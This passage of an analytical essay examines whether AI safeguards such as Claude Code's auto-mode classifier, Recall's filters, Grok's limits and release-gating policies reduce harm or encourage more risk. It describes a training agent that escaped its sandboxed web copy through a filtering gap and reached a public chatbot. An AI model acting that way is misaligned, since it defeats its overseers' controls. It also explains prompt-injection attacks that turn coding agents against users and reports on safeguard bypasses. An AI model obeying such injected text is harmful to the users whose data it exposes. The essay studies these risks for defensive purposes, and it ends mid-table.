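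People might do better here than in Anthropic's experiment because users know which files are theirs, but only if they read the approval prompt. Yang and colleagues didn't test people. When they used a stronger model as Claude Code's checker, misses fell from 10 to 1, but the model had refused to judge the cases, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, the stronger model blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23 with the original checker.

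Stating the limits in the request worked much better. Adding a sentence that specified whose files the agent could touch, and where, cut the miss rate to 8% for Claude Code and to between 20 and 26% for the other two. The checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents redid the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, so the checkers had none to catch.

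The break-even point moves a long way with these assumptions:

| Who or what checked before | Share the classifier misses | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11% | 9.1 |
| The average tester, who caught 13.6% | 11% | 7.8 |
| The average tester | 17%, as with the 52 real cases | 5.1 |
| The average tester | 54%, as with vague requests | 1.6 |
| A reviewer who catches 60% | 11% | 3.6 |
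| A reviewer who catches 95% | 11% | 0.45 |

The row for vague requests combines two kinds of test, and nobody knows whether the testers would also have let through 86.4% of those actions. In the last row, harm would more than double even if the agent attempted no more dangerous commands than before. Auto mode therefore probably reduces harm greatly for the typical user but increases it for the most careful users, unless they keep approving their most important work manually.

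### The 11% and prompt injection

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted in an August 2026 blog post that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but noted that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. If each dangerous command has an independent 11% chance of passing, there is about an even chance that at least one of six gets through. At the testers' miss rate, at least one would almost certainly get through.

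An attacker who finds a command that passes the check can reuse it rather than rely on chance. Willison therefore worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, to turn the agent against its user. In one example from the post, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download command steals the user's data, but to a checker it could look like an ordinary part of the job.

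Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to measure this risk. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But most of the protection came from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attacks, or about one in 1,100, succeeded against the latest models with no permission checks and no classifier. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average, so the test can't show whether the classifier helped.

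The separate check made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with its automatic reviewer. At those rates, a user who switched to the reviewer would have to face about 3.3 times as many attacks for the same number to succeed. After the test, OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer, which may perform differently.

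Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks tuned against a current one might succeed more often. It also compared auto mode with an unguarded agent rather than with people approving actions by hand, so the results provide little evidence about whether replacing human approval made prompt injection more or less likely to succeed.

A separate exercise with the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier more directly by planting artificial attacks in records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and meanwhile prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Limiting access reduces the severity of an attack even when every other check fails.

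### Whether growing trust is risk compensation

People were giving agents more freedom before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed usage from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

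Anthropic thinks new users of coding agents supervise by approving each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users' trust in the agent may be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

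The extra interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or correct it (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. An interruption often comes too late to stop a dangerous command, because the command can delete a database before the user has finished reading it.

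The rise in automatic approval began before auto mode's classifier was introduced, so it can't be risk compensation in response to the classifier. It could be risk compensation in response to better models, but that would look the same in usage records as sensible trust in an agent that makes fewer mistakes. One way to tell them apart is to see whether people keep checking the agent's work where a mistake would do serious harm.

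Some interviews suggest that people check coding agents more closely when the stakes are higher. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found that people adjusted their oversight to the stakes, although they sometimes failed to notice that they were checking too little. Vorwerck interviewed a Gusto engineer who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when the agent can touch live infrastructure.

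*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, is less reassuring. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action, the opposite of what one would expect if people checked more carefully when the stakes were higher.

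Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review. But they found no significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards, such as restricted access, in any of 110 comparisons. If safeguards made developers more willing to take risks, those who used more of them would be expected to grant more autonomy. Selection could hide such an effect, as it can with drivers who choose safer cars, because cautious developers may both add safeguards and grant less autonomy. The answers also rely on memory, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

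The evidence suggests that people stop checking more out of habit and convenience than because they feel protected. Checking is tedious, and they give it up much as drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel to silence Autopilot's reminders. Tedium doesn't affect the classifier in auto mode, though using one could still encourage people to hand over riskier work.

### An experiment on overreliance

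Only an experiment can properly separate these causes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant proposed went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group had a model that let the safest actions through and passed the rest to the participant. A third wrote rules in advance that said "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money:

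| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model screened first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who approved every action did far better than Anthropic's testers. They had only 18 decisions to make and nothing else to do, while the testers were busy coding and faced many more prompts. The two groups also judged different actions, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from fatigue. Some participants may also have been happy to buy the lounge pass.

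The model had passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. People who decided everything themselves approved 40%. Risk compensation would produce a difference in this direction, but it could easily be chance.

The people who wrote rules relied on them more clearly. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Even counting the actions their "never" rules stopped, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people with no rules. Setting up a protection may have made them less careful, which would be risk compensation. Yan instead interprets the result as a gap between stating a preference and committing to it. The comparison also isn't fully randomized, because Yan recruited extra participants for this group later.

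Auto mode differs from all three designs because it usually blocks a risky action instead of asking about it. In Yan's experiment, a model that blocked everything it flagged would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, compared with the 54% that people stopped when they made the final decision. But it would also have stopped three of the 11 actions the task required.

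## What happened after AI products launched with safeguards

Yan could decide which of the 113 people in the permissions experiment got a safeguard. Nobody does that for a product on general sale, so the evidence after a launch is mostly what journalists, researchers and regulators find when they check whether the safeguard did what the company said it should.

Automatic brakes prevent crashes that were already happening before cars had bigger screens, so a car with both can be safer than the old model. Many safeguards on AI products, however, protect only against the hazard the new capability introduced. Even a perfect safeguard of that kind only returns harm to its level before the launch, unless the product also replaces something more dangerous.

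### Microsoft Recall

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for new Windows laptops that saves a screenshot every few seconds and lets the owner search the screenshots later. An intruder could find a record of nearly everything the owner has looked at, including messages and bank pages that would otherwise not have been saved.

The first design of Recall kept its screenshots on the laptop and let users pause, filter or delete them. These safeguards did not satisfy the security researchers who examined it before release. Kevin Beaumont found that Recall stored its database in plain text (The Register, *Tested*, 2025), and Alexander Hagenah published a tool that could extract the contents (iTnews, *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*).

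Microsoft changed the design within weeks. Its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that Recall would be off by default, that users would have to prove they were present before searching, and that the company had encrypted the search index. On June 13, five days before the planned launch, Microsoft withdrew the general release and said that volunteer testers would get Recall first.

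Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described a redesign that decrypts the pictures only inside a protected area of memory, and only for a limited time after the user signs in. Microsoft said the time limit restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with a genuine login. A filter, on by default, was meant to reduce how many passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers Recall saved. Microsoft's attack team and an outside security company tested the design. In April 2025, Microsoft released Recall as an opt-in feature for owners of suitable laptops.

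The Register then tried the filter on one laptop:

| On the screen | What Recall did |
|---|---|
| Card number on an ordinary payment form | Left it out |
| Card number on a form without words such as "checkout" | Saved it |
| Chrome's password manager | Left it out |
| A list of usernames and passwords without those words | Saved it |
| Photo of a passport | Left it out |
| The same photo, partly covered by another window | Saved it |

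The filter works some of the time, but it seems to depend on labels and context that real documents often lack. One reporter's tests of awkward cases aren't enough to estimate what share of passwords it misses in ordinary use. The Register also found that anyone with the owner's PIN could look through the whole history, even from another computer, which encryption doesn't prevent. Peter Snyder, a privacy researcher at the browser company Brave, worried about victims of domestic violence, whose partners could see that they had been looking for support or a way to leave.

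In March 2026 Hagenah reported to Microsoft that malicious software could still get Recall's contents once the owner had signed in. Hagenah did not attack the encryption, and called it sound, but said the protection around it was weak. Microsoft closed the case on April 3, saying that this behaviour was within Recall's documented design. Ford had given the NTSB a similar answer about BlueCruise. iTnews also reported that Hagenah could reach some screenshots and metadata without signing in.

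Requiring users to opt in protects a computer's owner, who can decline, but does much less for the people the owner talks to, whose messages also appear on the screen. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots by default on Windows 11. jlund (2025) explains in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* that Microsoft had given app developers no proper way to keep their content out of Recall, so Signal used a setting intended for copyrighted films. This setting can break screen readers for people with poor sight. It also protects messages only on the computer where it is on, so the sender depends on the recipient to leave it on.

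GeekWire (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall by April 2026, and that criminals had already written code to steal its pictures. The PC count doesn't show how many people were harmed, so it can't settle whether the safeguards made Recall safe enough. Leaving Recall off by default may have reduced exposure more than the filter did. If, hypothetically, a quarter of the owners who could use Recall turned it on, exposure would be 75% lower than if it were on for all of them, and no filter in The Register's test looks that reliable.

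Recall is a fairly good example of outside scrutiny working before release. Microsoft never shipped the plain-text version as a standard feature, and two years later even the researcher who had embarrassed the company considered the new encryption sound. Recall did less well as a product. In January 2026, Windows Central reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft considered Recall in its existing form a failure. By October the company was testing an alternative that does not monitor the screen, according to *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada* (Simões, 2026). That change removes the main hazard along with much of the capability.

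### Grok's image editing

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, it gained a feature that let X users alter photographs with a short written request. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "remove her clothes" as an example. The people in the photographs had no say, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

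A spokesperson for X told TechSpot (2026) that the company removes illegal content and permanently suspends accounts, and that it would treat anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal material like someone who uploaded it. But X suspends an account only after the picture exists and strangers have seen it. Fatimah (2026) reported on January 3, in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, that Grok's account had posted that there had been "lapses in safeguards".

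Three groups estimated the scale of Grok's sexualized image output. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used two AI models to sort 525,000 of Grok's images for the New York Times and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, classified a random sample of 20,000. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers a separate collection of over 20,000.

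| | What they counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65% |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

The differences are smaller than they look. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, so images of women in minimal clothing would make up about 43% of the total, close to the Times figure. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total of 3 million probably includes some pictures that nobody objected to. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 found in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

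The figures for Grok allow a rough net judgement, which is unusual for such a case. Its account posted 311,762 images in the nine days up to December 30 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, of which at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. Even if all the earlier images had been sexualised, the number of sexualised images would have risen almost sixfold. A safeguard would have had to block 83% of the later sexualised images just to return to that overestimated baseline.

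Most of the increase came from greater use of the feature. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. A developer that tested the feature before launch could have measured how often it agreed to undress someone, but would have had a hard time predicting that the company's owner would start a craze.

On January 8 X restricted image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. That drop is some of the better evidence in these cases that a safeguard worked, though the restriction came after the harm. The paywall reduced use without making any given request less likely to succeed. A week later X also restricted what users could request. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok's account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for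 any user. Conger and colleagues found that it then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because crazes fade and governments had started investigating. The limits also didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. A researcher who counted only public posts would record each person who moved to the app as a success for the safeguard. The move does help in one way, because Grok no longer publishes the picture, but the person in it still hasn't consented and is less likely to find out about it.

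### The European ban

Regulators almost immediately opened investigations of X under the European Union's existing laws on online platforms and personal data, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). The scandal also led to a new ban in the EU's AI Act. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

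A law only against apps built to make fake nude images of people would not have covered Grok, a general chatbot. The EU ban therefore also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures against such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

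The ban requires companies to include the safeguard if they sell the capability, rather than leaving it optional. It also depends on the bystander's consent, whereas most product safeguards depend only on what the user wants. Because the ban applies to the AI system, a company that fixed its social media account but not its app would presumably still be in violation.

How strictly regulators will enforce it is less clear. In mid-2026 a national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not yet fully defined the practical arrangements, including how national authorities and the European AI Office would divide the work. The words "reasonable" and "adequate" are also open to interpretation. A filter that stops 99% of requests could be considered adequate, even though it would still let through at least 2,000 sexualised images of women a day at the volume of early January, which was at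 least 200,000 a day.

### ChatGPT and teenagers

With ChatGPT, the safeguards came almost three years after the capability. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In *Helping people when they need it most*, posted the day of the lawsuit, the company acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, which are the kind a teenager has when confiding in a chatbot for months.

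OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the teenager gets stricter content limits. The parent can set quiet hours, turn off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if the company sees signs of acute distress. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI notifies the parent.

ChatGPT's parental controls don't protect teenagers whose families never set them up, and the teenagers at greatest risk may be the ones whose parents don't know how they use ChatGPT. Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post got around the controls by logging out and opening a new account, as he reports in *I broke ChatGPT's new parental controls in minutes* (2025).

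Age prediction, which OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026, deals with the first problem. ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed and what times of day it is active. If the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage limits without waiting for a parent. Adults can remove the limits by verifying their age.

As a made-up example, suppose the teenage limits prevent half of the harm to teenagers who have them. If parents link 10% of teenagers' accounts, the limits prevent 5% of the harm to all teenagers. If age prediction finds 80% of teenagers, the same limits prevent 40%. This eightfold difference comes from how many teenagers have the limits, so a company that tested only how well the limits work on a linked account would miss it. If one user in ten is a teenager and age prediction also wrongly flags 5% of adults,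 it restricts 45 adults for every 80 teenagers it protects.

The most encouraging figures concern the model's answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. Unacceptable answers fell from 23% to 9%, so such conversations would have to become about 2.6 times as common to produce as many unacceptable answers as before. This safeguard also applies to teenagers who lie about their age.

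OpenAI chose and graded those tests itself, and better answers don't necessarily save lives. OpenAI estimated in the post that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some may have sought help because of it, but nobody has counted either group.

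### Agents that can use people's accounts

OpenAI and Meta released personal agents in 2026. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web on its own initiative, send email and buy things, using accounts the user has connected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). OpenAI offered it to customers on more expensive plans in September and to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. Meta's Muse grew faster. Mark Zuckerberg said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up in a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

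The hazards are familiar from coding agents, but the damage is different. An agent can misread a vague request and buy the wrong thing, or follow a prompt injection in an email. The simplest protection is choosing which accounts to connect, because an agent without access to a bank card can't spend money with it. But each added account makes the agent more useful, so people have a reason to keep connecting more, and they may do so more readily if nothing has gone wrong so far.

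Ten million users is an incomplete measure of exposure. If each of them had an agent that took ten actions a day, and one action in a million did serious harm, there would be 100 serious incidents a day. At one in a billion, there would be one every ten days. These rates are hypothetical, but a developer would struggle to tell them apart in tests before launch, and the number of sign-ups wouldn't help. To judge net safety, we would need to know how many unwanted emails agents sent and unwanted purchases they made, and roughly how many mistakes people make when they do these chores themselves.

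Bystanders are easy to overlook here too. The people who receive emails written by an agent haven't agreed to its use, even though the user has. Someone who shares a calendar or a family account with the user is in the same position as Signal's users were with Recall.

OpenAI's staged release is a sensible precaution because an early fault affects fewer people. But a staged release reduces harm only if the company learns from the first stage and is willing to delay the second.

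### Chatbots' answers about voting

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on the practical details of voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports that 14% of their answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Someone given a wrong deadline or polling place can lose their chance to vote, and may not find out until it is too late.

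Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. This interface can lack protections that Anthropic adds to its own app. The objection is reasonable for the app, since the test may overstate how often people who use it get a wrong answer.

But the non-profit says it got comparable results on Claude's website. If that is right, either missing safeguards were not the main problem or the website's safeguards didn't do much. A voter who asks a question through another company's product also can't know which safeguards that company has switched on, and a wrong answer is still wrong if the safeguard was off. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, but only a repeat of the test could confirm that.

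We can't tell from the error rates which chatbot misled the most people. If more than about 3.3 times as many voters asked ChatGPT such questions as asked Claude, ChatGPT gave more wrong answers in total despite its much lower error rate. The test also didn't compare the chatbots with the sources voters would otherwise have used. An election office's website should be more accurate than a chatbot that is wrong a third of the time, but a voter's vague memory of what a neighbour said might not be.

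### Defaults, routes and bystanders

| | On by default? | Every route covered? | When did it arrive? | Bystanders protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Yes, and Recall itself is off | No, software can get the data after a login | Before general release, after criticism | Only where an app blocks capture |
| Grok's limits on X | Yes | No, they left out the app and website | After mass harm | Partly |
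| ChatGPT's parental controls | No | No, a new account avoids them | After reported harm | Not their purpose |
| ChatGPT's age prediction | Yes | Only if it recognises the teenager | After reported harm | Not its purpose |
| Choosing accounts for Dots | The user decides | Only accounts left unconnected | With the capability | No |
| Claude's voting safeguards | In Anthropic's own app | Perhaps not in the developer interface | Before the test | Not their purpose |

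The most common weakness is that companies tend to attach a safeguard to one way of using a product, such as a social media account or a linked profile, when the capability is available in several. A safeguard built into the model, like the retraining of GPT-5, avoids much of this problem because it applies wherever the model is used. Claude Code's auto mode falls between these two approaches, since its check works only in sessions that use the mode.

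Timing matters most when harm can't be undone. X could delete a picture, but people who had seen it would still remember it. Microsoft fixed the plain-text database before customers were using the product, but it made the fix because outsiders had seen an early version. Even a well-intentioned company would have missed that chance if it had kept its product secret until launch.

Bystanders did worst, because they can't choose the settings or avoid the harm by not using the product. Under the European rule for automated cars, no category of road user should face more risk. Applied to AI products, that rule would have barred the first version of Grok's editing feature, regardless of the benefits to users.

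### What case reports leave out

These five cases can't be used to estimate how often AI safeguards fail. They are included partly because something went wrong or a journalist thought it might, and safeguards that work usually get no coverage. Suppose companies launch 100 products with safeguards, and 90 of the safeguards work. If journalists write about eight of the ten failures and two of the 90 successes, 80% of the stories describe failures, although only 10% of the safeguards failed.

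Even companies themselves have trouble measuring how much harm their safeguards prevent. X could count the requests that Grok refused after January 14, but that would not give the number of pictures prevented, because some people would have tried several times, some would have given up anyway, and others went to the app. Similarly, a parent who gets an alert from ChatGPT may intervene and save a child, or may find that the child was writing a story, and a count of alerts would include both cases.

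News reports can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens unless someone also counts the occasions when nothing went wrong. One reporter with one laptop showed that Recall's filter misses some card numbers, and a single crash in Texas showed that BlueCruise could drive too fast for its brakes to stop the car in time. The Grok estimates are more useful than the rest because the images were public and researchers could sample them at random. Recall's screenshots, conversations with ChatGPT and an agent's purchases are private, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish.

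None of the five cases has a proper comparison group either. OpenAI's staged release of Dots comes closest, because for about two months some subscribers had the agent and others didn't. But the first group had chosen to pay more, and probably differed from the rest in how many accounts they had and how much they knew about computers. If OpenAI had randomly chosen who got early access from those who wanted it, comparing unwanted purchases and compromised accounts in the two groups would have measured the combined effect of the agent and its safeguards. To measure the effect of the safeguards alone, OpenAI would also have had to vary them, for instance by randomly giving some users a confirmation step before purchases above a certain amount.

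## Whether better safeguards lead AI companies to release more

When AI companies find a better safeguard, they can release the same system with less risk, or a more capable system with about the same risk. Drivers with better brakes may make a similar choice by following the car ahead more closely. AI companies decide before launch, so crash records and usage data can't show which option they choose. The evidence has to come from their written policies, from what they released and when, and from one experiment in which people played the part of rival companies.

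### A safety technique that sold chatbots

An early argument about whether better safeguards lead companies to release more concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down.

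In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to fine-tune the language model GPT-3. This made the model somewhat more truthful and less toxic. It also made the model far more appealing. People preferred the answers of a fine-tuned version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

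Critics said that RLHF had made language models pleasant enough to sell, and that the resulting money and competition sped up the field. Paul Christiano, one of the technique's inventors, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that companies could have got much of the same commercial benefit from simpler methods, such as training models to imitate good answers. He also argued that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could tackle harder problems. If they had held back, he said, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden jump in its capabilities.

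We can't observe what would have happened in 2022 without RLHF, so the size of its effect is still a guess. The critics are probably right that ChatGPT started a boom, but that doesn't show that the boom needed RLHF. With RLHF, the safeguard and the capability are also the same thing, so a developer can't add one without the other. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons, by contrast, has little commercial use of its own, but it can be worth a lot to a company if it makes a release possible.

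### Safeguards as a condition of release

Many leading AI companies have policies that tie releases to safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger protection. All twelve include safeguards for released models, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

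OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat. OpenAI may release such a model only after it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model is Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI needs safeguards during the development of a Critical model as well. A group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, its top management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

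Under a rule like this, a safeguard stops some misuse but also lets the company release a model it would otherwise have to hold back. Suppose a company's current model causes 10 units of expected harm a year, and its policy allows up to 20. A new model would cause 100 without protection. A safeguard that stops 80% of that harm brings it down to 20, so the company replaces the old model with the new one. Harm is then 80% lower than it would be if the new model had no safeguard, but twice as high as it was with the old model. The safeguard would have to stop 90% to keep harm at the old model's level.

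This resembles risk homeostasis, except that the company has put its preferred level of risk in writing. In the example, better safeguards can lead to ever more capable models, but the fixed limit caps the harm at 20 units. The developer in Trammell's model has no such limit, which is partly why safety work can backfire there. But actual policies rarely give a number. They use phrases such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" and Anthropic's "acceptable levels", which leave the judgement to a company that wants to release its product.

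Boeing's MCAS software is an example from aviation of a safeguard that made a product possible. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing responded to a new Airbus by putting larger engines on its existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and in 2018 and 2019 faulty readings caused it to push down the noses of two planes, which crashed.

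Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are under similar pressure and can complete every safety process while still drifting toward failure. Each release that goes well makes the next one easier to approve, even if the new model is much more capable. They chose their three historical disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how such drift happens but not how often it ends badly.

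### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In 2026, Anthropic treated better safeguards as grounds for a wider release. In April, the company gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It said it hoped to offer models of this class to all users once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. On June 9, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were now robust enough and launched Fable 5. As Axios notes in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months.

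The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers that pass risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. They cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival product. In the company's early data, Opus 4.8 answered requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the other sessions, Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5.

Anthropic built Fable 5's safeguards to release the model. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. It also accepted many more false alarms than in any earlier launch so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. Fable 5 costs less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which should increase its use further.

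This is compensation in the sense that Anthropic used better protection to offer a more capable product. But in Trammell's model, outsiders make AI safer and the company responds by raising capability. Here the company already wanted to release the model and built the safeguards so that it could. Without the prospect of a release, it might not have built them so soon, so it's misleading to treat them as a safety gain that would have existed anyway.

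How much risk the release added depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. If it would have kept these models restricted for another year, the safeguards led to a year of extra exposure, but if competition would have pushed it to release them anyway, the safeguards reduced the harm. The announcements don't show which would have happened. The classifiers also don't cover many hazards, such as an agent deleting a customer's files by mistake, and general release exposes far more people to such mistakes.

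A full judgement would also include the benefits. Anthropic reports that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to change a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic also says its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold using Mythos 5. Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so the drug research is a better argument for the restricted release of Mythos 5 than for the general release of Fable 5.

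The permission was also easy to lose. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The company found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass probably added little danger.

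Fable 5 returned on July 1 after a small flaw in its safeguard had kept the whole product off the market for more than two weeks. Its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

Customers press companies to loosen safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company walked back a hidden limit on AI research a day after launch, when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company adjusted its safety interventions again when it released Fable 5.1 in September. A company can reduce false alarms without letting more harm through. But if it uses a strict safeguard to justify a release and loosens that safeguard afterwards, the capability stays on the market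 with weaker protection.

### When safety rests on the safeguard

A company can argue that a model is safe because it can't do anything very dangerous, or because safeguards would prevent the harm. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI moved from the first argument to the second within about three months. All four said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. They were now relying on filters to block that help and on security to stop anyone stealing the models.

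Releasing more capable models makes a failed safeguard more harmful. A jailbreak can be dangerous if the model knows something useful about weapons, but gives an attacker nothing if it doesn't.

The blog's author thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence for their filters, that DeepMind had published almost none, and that xAI's claims were dubious. The author worried more about theft by governments and about models pursuing goals of their own, because both are much harder to prevent than misuse through a company's own service.

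By 2026 the argument had spread from biology to cyberattacks, and from released products to models still in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI needs safeguards even if it never releases the model.

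One of OpenAI's training safeguards failed on September 20. An agent that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed this couldn't happen. Reaching a chatbot isn't a disaster in itself, but these models were capable enough that OpenAI could no longer fall back on the argument that they couldn't do much damage.

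### Exceptions for rivals

Some policies let a company weaken its safeguards if competitors don't have comparable ones. The AI Lab Watch post quotes three such clauses as they stood in 2025:

| Company | When it might do less | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
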